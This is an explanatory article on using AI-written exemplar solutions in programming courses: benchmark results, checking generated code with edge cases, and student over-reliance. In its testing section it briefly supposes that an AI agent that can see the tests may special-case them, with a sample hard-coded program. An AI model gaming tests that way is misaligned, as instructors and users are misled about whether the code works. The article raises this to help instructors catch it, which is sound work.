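# AI-Generated Exemplar Solutions in Programming Courses: Errors, Over-reliance and Assessing Judgement of Code

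## What exemplar solutions are for and what AI changes

An exemplar solution (or model solution) is a complete program for a set exercise that students study or compare with their own attempt. Instructors have traditionally written these by hand, usually for fewer exercises than students would like. Since about 2021, AI systems have been able to write programs from plain descriptions, and anyone can now get a solution to almost any beginner's exercise in seconds. Some computing education researchers see this as a chance to change what programming courses teach and grade, since students could spend less effort writing programs and more judging them. They also worry that students who can always get an answer will learn less.

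### How an introductory course works

The first university programming course, called CS1 in the research literature, consists mostly of practice. Students read a short task description, write a small program and submit it for automatic marking, dozens of times a term. According to *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Denny and colleagues, 2023), the report of an international working group on AI in computing education, decades of evidence about how students learn support this routine.

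Tests and an exam then decide much of the grade. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) describes a 16-week Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Students take it after a first course in Python, but the routine is much the same: weekly videos, quizzes and homework, with automatic feedback and unlimited resubmissions. Two 105-minute programming tests and a one-hour exam account for nearly 64% of the marks, and students may not use AI in any of them.

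Automatic marking usually runs the student's program on a set of inputs and compares its output with the expected output. Instructors often keep these checks secret, as hidden tests, because a student who knew them could write a program that only prints the right answers. Hidden tests give an estimate of correctness, meaning that a program does what its specification requires on every permitted input.

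A score from hidden tests is only an estimate of whether a program is correct. For example, an exercise might ask for the average of a list of numbers, or zero if the list is empty. A program that divides the sum by the number of items gives the right answer on every ordinary list, but crashes on an empty one because it divides by zero. Programmers call a permitted but unusual input like this an edge case. If no hidden test includes an empty list, this incorrect program gets full marks.

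Code quality covers differences between correct programs, such as readability, structure, simplicity and efficiency. One student might compute the average in three clear lines and another in fifteen, sorting the list first for no reason, but both programs would pass the same tests.

### A solution before the attempt, or after it

Students look for exemplar solutions either to check their own code or to get help when they are stuck, according to Denny, Prather and colleagues (2023) in *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*. After an attempt, the solution works as feedback because students can see where it differs from their own program. Before an attempt, a solved problem can show students how to approach a similar one. For that purpose it should be a worked example, which shows the steps or reasoning as well as the final program.

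The case for worked examples comes from cognitive load theory. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Kalyuga, 2018) starts from the fact that working memory handles only a few pieces of information at once. People get around this limit with schemas, the organised knowledge in their long-term memory. For example, 25 × 25 × 4 is easier for someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100, because they have less to hold in working memory.

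A beginner in programming has few schemas. If an exercise needs a running total and the student has never seen one, they have to find the idea by trial and error while also remembering the syntax of a loop. This search uses up the memory they need to learn the idea, and a worked example removes it. In well-structured subjects such as mathematics and physics, beginners who study examples can pick up problem-solving skills more effectively than those who only solve problems. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) summarises this research and adds the condition that learners have to process the reasoning actively rather than skim a finished answer.

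The benefit of worked examples shrinks as students learn. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment on coordinate geometry that split learners at the median of a pre-test. In each half, some learners practised problems and others studied worked examples. The worked-example group did significantly better on the final test among the less knowledgeable learners, but there was no significant difference among the more knowledgeable.

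Sometimes the advantage reverses, because a learner who already has a working method must spend effort reconciling it with somebody else's explanation. This is called the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga cautions that a full reversal doesn't always happen, especially where the gap between novices and experts is small. "Expertise" here is specific to one kind of task, so a student can be an expert on loops and a novice on recursion (functions that call themselves) in the same week. A single policy on model solutions for the whole term would fit that student badly.

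It is less clear how much of this applies to an ordinary exemplar solution. *A Review of Worked Examples in Programming Activities* (2022) found established work in some areas, such as examples that label the subgoals of a program, and gaps in others. A bare program also differs from a worked example because it leaves out the reasoning behind it, and the research on cognitive load mostly concerns examples that include that reasoning.

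### The argument for AI-written exemplars

The best-known case for using AI here is *Programming Is Hard* (Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2022), a position paper that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in conference proceedings in 2023. Its argument has three steps.

1. Students want exemplar solutions, and instructors do not always have time to write and publish one for every exercise, let alone for old test and exam questions. AI can produce them cheaply, so students can check their work while they practise.
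2. Most programming problems have many possible solutions, which novices do not always realise. A code-generating model will often give different programs for the same request, so it can show students that variety. (Becker and colleagues cite variation theory, on which learners come to notice a feature of a thing by seeing it vary.)
3. Introductory courses often grade correctness and pay less attention to quality or style. Once correct programs are easy to get, assessment can move to comparing several correct solutions and judging how good they are.

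The third step relies on research about peer review, in which students comment on each other's work. That research reports that students benefit from looking at many solutions, including flawed ones, so even AI-generated programs of unknown quality might be useful material. Students could discuss them or refactor them (rewrite them more cleanly without changing what they do).

The steps are not equally well supported. The first is mostly a claim about labour and is hard to dispute. The second had some supporting data. Denny and colleagues describe an experiment with the Rainfall problem, a classic beginner's exercise in averaging values. They gave OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, seven versions of the problem 50 times each, and the 350 resulting programs varied a good deal in structure. But some of that variety came from incorrect programs. On average, the programs scored only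 about 50% on ten test cases, and they did badly when the input held no valid values to average.

The third step is a proposal. Becker and colleagues offered no trial in which students learned more from judging AI-written programs than from writing their own, and they knew of no study of the style of AI-generated code. Denny and colleagues repeated the argument almost unchanged a year later, but this adds little independent weight because all six of the earlier paper's authors are among the later paper's ten.

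### The risks in the same paper

About a third of Becker and colleagues' paper concerns what could go wrong. They quote a warning from Codex's developers that its suggestions may "superficially appear correct" while doing something other than what the user wanted, which is a particular problem for novices. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions, also made more basic errors. It produced Python with syntax errors in 11% of its solutions, and 35% of its C++ solutions did not compile, so they could not run.

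Correct AI-generated code can also be unsuitable for students. The models were trained on public code, much of it by experienced programmers, so the style of their output may be too advanced for beginners to follow or may conflict with what the instructor teaches. Students who study such a program as an exemplar may learn little from it.

Becker and colleagues also discuss misconduct, comparing AI with contract cheating, in which a student pays someone else to do the work. A human contractor might leak the arrangement or sell the same program twice, which a similarity check could catch. An AI system removes that second person, and its answers vary from one request to the next. This variation also makes AI attractive in the second step of their argument.

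Their last major worry is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output without the checking or thinking that the task or the learning requires. Students who get used to ready suggestions may stop reading the problem properly. The first step of the argument seems most vulnerable to this objection, since it assumes that students ask for a model solution only after they have tried the exercise and either finished or got stuck, and the tool does not enforce that order.

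### What models could do in 2022, and what they can do now

Becker and colleagues were writing about much weaker systems than today's. Codex solved 29% of the problems in its developers' benchmark in one try, and 70% with repeated sampling. The benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard formula for scoring repeated attempts. Researchers draw *n* programs for a problem, count the *c* programs that pass every test, and work out the chance that a random selection of *k* programs includes at least one that passes:

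pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the final score is the average over all problems. If 3 of 10 programs pass, a single pick succeeds 30% of the time, but a selection of five includes a passing program about 92% of the time (1 − 21/252). So a model that is usually wrong can still score well on repeated sampling. The higher figure is only useful to someone who can tell which programs are correct. The benchmark's developers had hidden tests for that, which a student practising at home usually does not have.

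Real exams showed the same gap. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) reports that Codex answered 43.5% of the questions from a first programming course correctly on its first try. When researchers let it resubmit under the same penalties as students, it scored about 78% on each of two exams. Denny and colleagues put that at 17th place in a class of 71.

The leading models now score 95% or more on HumanEval, and *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the benchmark. Results on real coursework better indicate what an instructor would get. Lepp and Kaimre gave five chatbots the Tartu course's own tests, in Estonian and with no extra instructions, and graded each chatbot's first answer by the same rules as students' answers. Each chatbot wrote programs for three versions of each programming test, and the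 table gives the average scores.

| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 30.73 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16 | 29.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Student average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.9 |

The two low averages each come from one program that did not compile and so scored zero. Copilot mishandled some quotation marks, and Claude left out a library import. The other 28 programs all scored at least 15 out of 16. Anyone who tried to run either failed program would notice the error immediately, so these are fairly mild cases of the problem that worried Becker and colleagues.

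The finding that chatbot solutions are a poor match for beginners has held up better. To sort a list, every chatbot used a technique outside the course's core materials, and several used other methods that the course had not presented. Some added methods that the task did not require. None of this is an error, and the programs would pass most hidden tests, but a student in week 13 might not be able to read them. The chatbots were also weaker on short conceptual questions than on whole programs. For example, all five wrongly stated that a Java interface (a list of the methods that a class must provide) cannot contain constants. Such errors matter in worked examples, where the explanation has to be right as well as the code.

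These scores come from one course, and each chatbot had one try at each task. They probably understate what available models can do, since four of the five chatbots were free versions and stronger models were already on the market. Michels and colleagues report that one of those stronger models, Claude Fable 5, scored 95% in June 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. GPT-4 scored under 2% on the original version of that benchmark in 2023.

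The first step of the 2022 argument now has much stronger support, and it is also less of a choice. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates said they use generative AI to help with assessed work. At Tartu, 87.8% of respondents to a course survey had used an AI assistant for the course at least once. Prather and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that the routine of many small, automatically checked programs "may have become obsolete". That is persuasive as a claim about what unsupervised homework marks measure, but it seems too strong as a claim about learning, since a student who does the exercises still gets the practice.

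### The decisions an instructor faces

An instructor who wants to use AI-written solutions must first check them for errors and for whether the class could follow them. The instructor must then decide when students should see a solution and whether they should get all or only part of it, which depends a good deal on what students do with a ready solution. If the aim is to show that a problem has more than one good answer, the instructor must also pick several programs whose differences are worth a beginner's attention. Comparing these programs can become an assignment in which students test, criticise or repair code they did not write, and the instructor needs a fair way to grade their judgements. It makes sense to settle all this before deciding how much of the final grade should rest on such work and how much on programs that students write themselves.

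## Checking an AI-written solution before students see it

The Tartu results show that current models get most introductory exercises right, so an instructor could reasonably ask whether checking solutions is still worth the time.

It probably is, because courses publish solutions in bulk. Suppose that 1% of AI-written solutions are faulty and that the faults occur independently of each other. The chance that a set of 60 solutions contains at least one faulty program is then

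1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. The 1% is an illustrative rate, not a measured one. A check that caught nine faults in ten would cut the rate to 0.1% and the chance to about 6%. Real faults are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that misunderstands one exercise may misunderstand similar ones. With the same average rate, clustering makes a completely clean set more likely, but a bad set would then contain several wrong programs on the same topic.

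Measured failure rates depend heavily on the model and on how strictly its programs are marked. *A Comparison of Generative AI Solutions and Textbook Solutions in an Introductory Programming Course* (Bekkering and Harrington, 2025) compared a C++ textbook's own solutions to 152 exercises with programs from ChatGPT, using the GPT-4 version in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Bekkering judged whether each program met every stated requirement. ChatGPT succeeded on 78.9% of the exercises and the textbook on 90.8%. A single missed requirement was enough to fail a program, and the model dates from about 2023, so an instructor today should expect far fewer failures than one in five. The textbook's failures are harder to discount, and they show that human-written exemplars need checking too. In two exercises, the book got the mathematics wrong where ChatGPT got it right.

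Checking works best in a fixed order. The instructor first settles the specification, then generates the program, runs independent tests and tries edge cases. The instructor then reads the code, compares it with what the class has learned, and checks any explanation.

### Settle the specification

The Rainfall problem shows why this comes first. The task is to write a function that takes a list of rainfall readings and returns the average of the non-negative ones before the sentinel 999, a special value that marks the end of the data. For [3, -1, 5, 999, 7], the answer is 4.0, the average of 3 and 5, because −1 is an invalid reading and 7 comes after the sentinel.

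This description leaves out what the function should return if there are no valid readings, and what it should do if 999 never appears. The examples here return 0 in the first case and use the whole list in the second. Another instructor might prefer to return Python's special value None in the first case, because 0 is also the result for a completely dry week. Either choice works, but someone has to make it before judging any program. Otherwise it is left to the model, and the instructor may not notice that there was a choice.

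*Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (Sarsa, Denny and colleagues, 2022) describes such a gap. Codex generated an exercise about a fisherman who can throw fish back, but the description did not state what happens when the count for one kind of fish reaches zero. The sample solution removed that kind from the record. A student who kept it with a count of zero would also have followed the instructions, but their program would not have matched the sample solution.

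A precise specification prevents disagreements like this, but it can't show whether a particular program follows it.

### Generate the program

The request should contain the full specification, the programming language, a sample of the expected output and the constructs that students have learned. Bekkering and Harrington found that ChatGPT sometimes wrote in the wrong language unless they named one, and that prohibitions were unreliable. Asking ChatGPT not to use loops worked for an exercise that printed a triangle but failed for a slightly harder one that printed a diamond. They suggest stating what the program should use instead of what it should avoid.

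A program that meets the Rainfall specification might look like this:

```python
def rainfall(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r == 999:
            break
        if r >= 0:
            total += r
            count += 1
    if count == 0:
        return 0
    return total / count
```

Comparing two generated solutions can reveal a problem, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong or the specification is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. Suppose both programs treat "non-negative" as "positive" and test for `r > 0`. Both correctly return 4.0 for [3, -1, 5, 999, 7], but they also return 4.0 for [0, 4, 999], where the right answer is 2.0 because a dry day counts as a reading. Using a different model for the second solution might help a little, but two models can easily misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

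### Run tests that the model did not write

The instructor should choose the test inputs and work out the expected outputs by hand. If the model writes both the program and the tests, the same misreading of the assignment can end up in both, and the incorrect program will pass.

Early models made cruder errors, and AlphaCode often wrote code that could not run. Sarsa and colleagues had Codex write 240 exercises, of which 165 came with both a sample solution and tests. Only 51 of those solutions, about 31%, passed Codex's own tests. The most common cause of failure was that the program printed its answer while the test expected the function to return it. Other tests expected impossible results, such as [2, 4] for the even numbers in [1, 2, 3], so a failed test did not show that the solution was wrong. These figures are too old to tell us much about current models, but anyone writing a test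 still has to get the correct expected answer from somewhere.

A useful test also has to separate right programs from wrong ones. Here is the loop from a faulty version of Rainfall:

```python
    for r in readings:
        if r == 999:
            break
        if r >= 0:
            total += r
        count += 1
```

The last line is missing one level of indentation, so the program leaves negative readings out of the total but still counts them. An instructor who tested it only on [4, 6, 999] would publish it, because that list has no negative readings and the program correctly returns 5.0. On [3, -1, 5, 999, 7], it divides 8 by 3 and returns 2.67 instead of 4.0.

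Plausible output can hide larger mistakes. One assignment that Bekkering and Harrington gave ChatGPT asked for a table based on the first 50 numbers in a file, then another based on all of them. ChatGPT's program did not go back to the start of the file, so its second table left out the first 50 numbers. This mistake would be hard to spot by looking at the tables, but easy to catch with a small file and a total worked out by hand.

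Tests can also fail to catch a program that special-cases them:

```python
def rainfall(readings):
    if readings == [3, -1, 5, 999, 7]:
        return 4.0
    return 5.0
```

A program with hard-coded output passes both tests so far without calculating anything. Bekkering and Harrington considered this possibility and found no instances, so it may be rare in ordinary chatbot answers. It seems more likely when an AI agent can see the tests and keeps revising its program until they pass. In either case, keeping some tests out of the request and running them afterwards is an easy defence.

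### Try edge cases

Ordinary inputs rarely expose missing code. Suppose a program has the correct loop but leaves out the two lines that handle a count of zero. It works on every list with at least one valid reading, but on [999] it tries to divide zero by zero and crashes. Codex's Rainfall programs had a similar weakness.

Most of the edge cases come from the wording of the specification. "Non-negative" calls for testing zero and a negative number, "before the sentinel" a number after 999, and "average" an input with nothing to average. The table gives the results of five faulty programs on five inputs, with wrong results in bold.

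| Input | Correct answer | Counts negatives | No check for zero count | Skips 999 and carries on | Ignores zeros | Special-cases the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 6, 999] | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| [3, -1, 5, 999, 7] | 4.0 | **2.67** | 4.0 | **5.0** | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| [0, 4, 999] | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **4.0** | **5.0** |
| [-2, 999] | 0 | 0 | **crash** | 0 | 0 | **5.0** |
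| [999] | 0 | 0 | **crash** | 0 | 0 | **5.0** |

All five faulty programs pass on [4, 6, 999], the kind of example people tend to put in an exercise. The last two rows are both needed because one fault can mask another. A program that counts negatives and also lacks the check for zero would crash only on [999]. On [-2, 999], it would divide 0 by 1 and return the right answer by accident.

Programmers often measure how thorough tests are by statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run during testing, but this can mislead. For the program with no check for a zero count, the single input [3, -1, 5, 999, 7] runs every line and gives the right answer, so coverage is 100%. Coverage can't reveal the missing check because it counts only statements that are in the program. In the Codex experiment, the tests that passed covered 98% of statements on average, but they could still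 have missed faults of this kind.

A better check, called mutation testing, is to change a correct program slightly, for example by replacing `>=` with `>`, and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests are too weak to detect that mistake. The table shows a small example.

Testing edge cases also catches errors that come from the language rather than the exercise. *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) included three introductory problems as a baseline. On one of them, only 6 of 12 AI solutions were correct, and some of the incorrect ones misused a constant in Java or C. Both languages have a constant whose name suggests the lowest possible decimal number but whose value is practically zero. A program that starts from this constant to find the largest number in a list will work on almost any list someone would think to try, but if every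 number is negative, it returns a value that is not in the list. The errors on another baseline problem, which involved sorting, were more obvious. Programs read the input wrongly or sorted in the wrong order. All the tools solved the third problem.

Ordinary inputs can reveal errors. Bekkering and Harrington point out that a price of $25 can hide missing output formatting, while $24.78 is more likely to reveal it. They also found that most of ChatGPT's failures in the textbook's chapter on functions came from missing input checks, and some from logic errors. If an exercise requires the program to reject numbers outside a range, the tests need to include such numbers. Otherwise, it would be unfair to fail a program for accepting a negative age.

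### Read the code

Five tests cannot cover every possible list, so someone still has to read the program. Reading exposes the special-casing program at once, and can also reveal duplicated code, misleading variable names and mistakes that no one thought to test. But reading is a poor substitute for running the program, since a misplaced indent is easy to overlook in code that otherwise looks right.

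Readers can spot some faults only if they know the relevant rule. In *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, Overklift and Zaidman (2026) describe an example from their Java course for about 500 students at Delft University of Technology. In a lecture, they showed students a `Person` class that ChatGPT had written, with a name, an age and an `equals` method. This method decides whether two objects count as equal, and Java requires it to be symmetric, so if *a* equals *b*, then *b* must equal *a*.

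ChatGPT's method used `instanceof`, which accepts a `Person` or any class based on it. Suppose a programmer adds a `Student` class based on `Person`, with a student number and its own `equals` method of the same design. Comparing a person with a student of the same name and age then gives true, because every student is a person, but comparing the student with the person gives false, because not every person is a student. The code compiles without a warning. The course had taught `getClass()`, which accepts only objects of the same class and so keeps the comparison symmetric.

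It's debatable how serious this is, because the method works when every object is a plain `Person` and causes problems only when someone extends the class in a particular way. But students will reuse the pattern an exemplar teaches, and this one contradicted the previous lecture.

Overklift and Zaidman also asked ChatGPT to solve an old programming exam and marked the answer with their students, using the exam's grading scheme. The code compiled and looked good at first, but they gave it about 6.7 out of 10. It got a formula wrong and left out a method that the scheme required alongside `equals`. It also lost marks for incomplete tests, duplicated code, thin documentation and, less fairly, for breaking conventions that students knew but the exam did not state. The score is much lower than the near-perfect ones at Tartu, but it comes from one answer to one exam, and the marking scheme may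 explain as much of the difference as the model does. Overklift and Zaidman report that some of the mistakes surprised students, but they did not measure whether students became better at finding them.

Reading is also the main chance to catch insecure habits. Becker and colleagues noted in 2022 that AI-generated code could be insecure and that programming courses had largely ignored security for most of their history. A typical example in a beginner's program would be this line:

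```python
readings = eval(input("Readings: "))
```

An AI-written program that averages a list of numbers might use `eval` to read the list. If the user types [4, 6, 999], the program works, but `eval` runs any Python expression the user types, including one that deletes files. Ordinary tests of the average would not reveal this. The risk is small for homework run on a student's own laptop, but the same line in a web application would let strangers run code on the server. Students are likely to copy the line because it is short and comes from the instructor. Splitting the text and converting each piece to a number avoids the problem.

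### Check the fit with the course

A program can be correct and secure and still make a poor exemplar. This version of Rainfall passes every test in the table:

```python
from itertools import takewhile

def rainfall(readings):
    valid = [r for r in takewhile(lambda r: r != 999, readings) if r >= 0]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid) if valid else 0
```

An experienced Python programmer might prefer this solution. A beginner who has just learned loops would find a library import, a nameless function (`lambda`), a list built by a loop inside brackets (a list comprehension) and a condition inside a return statement, all in four lines. They could not easily compare it with their own attempt, because almost nothing in it matches what they wrote.

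Whether a construct is suitable depends on the class. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) asked students at two American colleges whether AI-generated programs resembled code they would write themselves. For programs with list comprehensions, 20 of 33 students at Wellesley said yes, compared with 9 of 24 at Oberlin. In interviews, five students said unfamiliar language features made generated code hard to understand, and one had only seen `lambda` "in passing".

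Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested comprehension more directly. They gave 32 students from introductory courses short programs by Code Llama, an AI model from Meta, and asked what each would output for three inputs. Students succeeded on only 32.5% of 160 tasks, and unfamiliar Python syntax was one of the main obstacles. The researchers had deliberately chosen a varied set of programs, including incorrect ones, so the figure doesn't show how often students would struggle with a carefully selected exemplar. It does suggest that short programs for beginners' exercises are not automatically readable by beginners. (Whether students notice faults in a ready solution is a separate problem.)

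An AI-written program can be better than the one students are expected to write and still be unsuitable for them. In one assignment that Bekkering and Harrington used, ChatGPT stored data in arrays, which the class had not yet covered. They thought this was better than reading the file repeatedly, as their students had to. An instructor in that position could publish a simpler program now and keep ChatGPT's for later in the term.

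Automatic tests don't help with any of this, as a large experiment on generated exercises shows. For *Automatic generation of introductory programming exercises with large language models*, Ta, Nguyen and Gottipati (2026) used two OpenAI models from early 2024 to generate 1,404 Python exercises with solutions and tests. One experienced instructor inspected them all. An exercise counted as ready to use only if its description was clear, its solution and tests were correct, and its difficulty matched the request. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and some sample exercises in the request, 51.3% of easy exercises were ready to use, but only 13.7% of hard ones. The stronger GPT-4 Turbo raised the figure for hard exercises to 29.1%. These figures don't measure how often the programs were wrong, since an exercise at the wrong level also failed.

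The researchers then compared the inspector's verdicts with those of an automatic filter that accepted any exercise whose solution passed its tests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two agreed on 81.6% of easy exercises but only 56.4% of hard ones. Many of the exercises meant to be hard worked but were not hard. Adding an AI check of difficulty raised agreement on hard exercises to 91.5%, but a filter that rejected every hard exercise would have agreed with the inspector about 86% of the time.

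The inspection took about a month. At that pace, checking 60 exercises would take about a working day, which seems reasonable for material that a course may reuse for years. Instructors can also save time with a short script that flags constructs the class has not reached, although it would miss confusing combinations of familiar constructs.

A person also needs to judge the solution's length and style. An AI-written solution may check for inputs that the specification rules out, or add a menu that nobody asked for. Either addition is defensible in professional software, but a beginner can't tell which lines the exercise needs. The simplest way to find unneeded code is to delete a part and see whether the program still meets the specification.

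In *Generative AI tools to generate summative assessment tasks*, Sindre, Kolås and colleagues asked three chatbots for master's-level exam questions with model solutions, including one that would deserve an A. Between July 2024 and March 2025, the A solutions they analysed averaged 31 to 42 lines, depending on the chatbot, and broke Python's official style guide five to nine times each. Many breaches are trivial, such as a missing blank line, but a course that deducts marks for them can't sensibly publish an exemplar that contains them. An exemplar can also follow the official guide but contradict what a course teaches. Some instructors discourage `break`, for example, which the correct Rainfall program above uses.

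An instructor who simplifies or restyles a program should rerun all the tests. Moving one line to tidy a loop can turn the correct Rainfall program into the one that counts negatives.

### Check the explanation

If the program will be used as a worked example, its explanation needs checking too, because a correct program can come with an incorrect explanation. Tests run only the code, so they can't detect this.

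In 2022, Sarsa and colleagues had Codex explain four programs line by line, five times each, and judged only 117 of 174 explanation lines correct (67%). Codex often described `speed > 100` as a speed below 100. The marking was strict, and a line also failed if it ignored that a condition applied only when an earlier condition was false. Current models should make far fewer such errors, though all five chatbots at Tartu still got a basic fact about Java interfaces wrong. Small errors at boundaries are probably the easiest to miss in a quick reading. For example, one of Codex's better explanations described a fine for speeds "more than 100 but less than 120", which left out a driver doing exactly 120.

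A reliable way to check a solution is to follow one input through the explanation and the code together. For [3, -1, 5, 999, 7], the total and count should be 3 and 1 after the first reading, stay the same after the −1, and become 8 and 2 after the 5. The loop then stops at 999, and the function returns 4.0. If the explanation says the −1 is "skipped" but the code still adds 1 to the count, either the explanation or the program is wrong. Comparisons need particular care because "more than zero" and "at least zero" treat 0 differently.

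An explanation can pass this check and still not help students learn. *Personalising LLM-Generated Worked Examples based on Skill Level in Introductory Programming*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, adapted AI-written worked examples to students' skill levels. Educators rated the examples highly, and students found them useful and well matched to their abilities, but the study was too small to give conclusive evidence that students learned more. Expert ratings are a reasonable way to screen out bad explanations, but they are weaker evidence of learning.

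The explanation is best checked last because earlier checks often change the program. If the instructor has replaced a list comprehension with a loop, the original explanation describes code that students will not see.

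## How students use a ready solution: missed errors, copying and over-reliance

A correct solution with a sound explanation helps only the students who work through it. Students also get many solutions from a chatbot instead of waiting for the published version, and no instructor has checked these. In either case, a student can finish an exercise, get full marks and learn very little.

### How a ready solution replaces learning

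A student who writes the Rainfall program has to notice that −1 is not a valid reading, work out when to stop, and decide what to do if there is nothing to average. With a ready solution, the student can skip all of this.

A student can paste a problem statement into a chatbot without reading it closely. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied what happens when students cannot do this. More than 900 students in an introductory C course saw each task as a picture and had to describe it in words to an AI model, which then wrote the code. Their most common mistakes involved leaving out key details. The researchers suggest that students either missed the importance of these details or relied on the AI to fill them in.

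In the experiment described in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, 65.2% of the participants who asked ChatGPT for code submitted something very close to its output at some point, but none did so on their first attempt. This gives some support to Becker and colleagues' assumption that students try an exercise before they ask for a solution. It also suggests that the risk of copying is highest when a student gets stuck.

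Students may accept code because it looks right. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) links this to two general tendencies, automation bias and cognitive offloading. Automation bias is people's habit of favouring an automated suggestion even when correct information contradicts it. Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid to save mental effort.

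Students know that AI makes mistakes. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 39.3% of the 61 students surveyed somewhat trusted AI-written code to work, the same share distrusted it, and none trusted it highly. But doubting AI code in general doesn't mean a student will check a particular program. One student in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) admitted, "I just copy the code without reading it".

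Once the program passes the tests, the student has no further reason to read it, and if it fails, the student can ask again. Pădurean and colleagues' students reported clarifying their requests more often than tracing the generated code or examining the test cases, though the tool did not let them edit the code, so they eventually had to change the request. In an earlier study, *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) watched 19 beginners use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. Some steered its suggestions towards a solution instead of writing code themselves, which the researchers called "shepherding". Others went from one wrong suggestion to the next and got lost ("drifting").

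Finally, the student mistakes recognising a solution for being able to produce it. Someone reading the finished Rainfall program can follow every line, including the check for a zero count, but thinking of that check when writing the program from scratch is much harder. A student who doesn't notice this difference has an illusion of competence, the false belief that they understand code or could write it themselves.

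In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) asked 21 students in an introductory C++ course to write a program that decides whether a series of numbers contains more positive or more negative ones. The students could use Copilot and ChatGPT, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Twenty finished within the 35 minutes allowed, but not all of them managed well. Some used AI to produce code they already intended to write, and ignored its bad suggestions. Others struggled throughout, and often thought they had done better than they had.

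Students with lower grades tended to have more of the difficulties that the tools introduced, such as suggestions that interrupted or misled them (r = −0.50). The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of these students would have struggled anyway. It does suggest that warnings are not enough, because the instructor had used both tools in class from the start and frequently discussed their wrong answers.

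### Wrong answers, missing understanding and broken rules

People who worry about AI in homework may have in mind wrong answers, right answers from students who don't understand them, or cheating. These problems can occur separately. Suppose a course publishes a model solution to Rainfall for study, lets students ask AI for explanations but not for code, and later sets the same exercise as homework.

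| Student | What the student does | Correct program? | Understands it? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | Writes her own loop but counts the negative readings | No | Mostly | No |
| Ben | Memorises the published solution and types it in | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | Gets code from a chatbot, traces it and can now write it alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Pastes chatbot code that crashes on [999] | No | No | Yes |

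Good hidden tests would catch Aino's and Dev's errors, but Ben would still get full marks. Ben would struggle to answer a few questions about the code, while Chloe would answer them easily. Better tests, questions about understanding and stricter rules therefore solve different problems, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

### Do students notice faults on their own?

A student who checks AI code can miss a fault or judge correct code to be faulty. Both error rates matter, because a student who called every program faulty would find every fault but also reject all the correct code.

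Few published studies report how often students notice errors in a ready solution, especially when no test fails, which is the case that matters most here. In *Decoding Logic Errors* (2023), 964 students in an introductory C course looked for bugs in three pieces of code, but they had been asked to find bugs, so they were already suspicious. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports that 917 students worked with AI code that could contain injected bugs and that 89.57% of sessions succeeded, but this figure measures completed tasks, not how often students noticed bugs unprompted.

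The closest measurement comes from programmers judging assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at some point in a program. In Rainfall, for example, an assertion after the loop that the count is at least zero would be correct, while one that the count is above zero looks just as reasonable but is wrong for [999], which leaves the count at zero. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

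These rates would be discouraging in a programming course. Suppose a student reads 100 AI-written solutions, 5 of them faulty, and judges them as well as those programmers judged assertions. The student would catch 2 or 3 of the faulty programs (5 × 0.49) and wrongly suspect about 25 of the correct ones (95 × 0.26), so about nine in ten suspicions would be wrong. It would be understandable if the student gave up checking after a few weeks of this, but they would then miss all five faulty programs.

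Beginners would probably do worse than these programmers at reading code. Zi and colleagues' students could predict the output of short AI-written programs only about a third of the time, and it is hard to spot a wrong result without knowing what the code does. A student with a complete program can still run it on [999] and see it crash. But the student has to think of trying [999], which students also learn to do by writing such programs and getting them wrong.

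### AI help and later performance without it

Claims that AI harms learning outnumber measurements of the harm. Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Benefits*, reviewed 224 papers on the harms of generative AI in computing education. Cognitive harms, such as shallow learning from copied code, were the most common category. They also had the highest proportion backed by evidence, at only 28.2%, even though the reviewers counted surveys and interviews as evidence. Controlled experiments are fewer, and their results differ.

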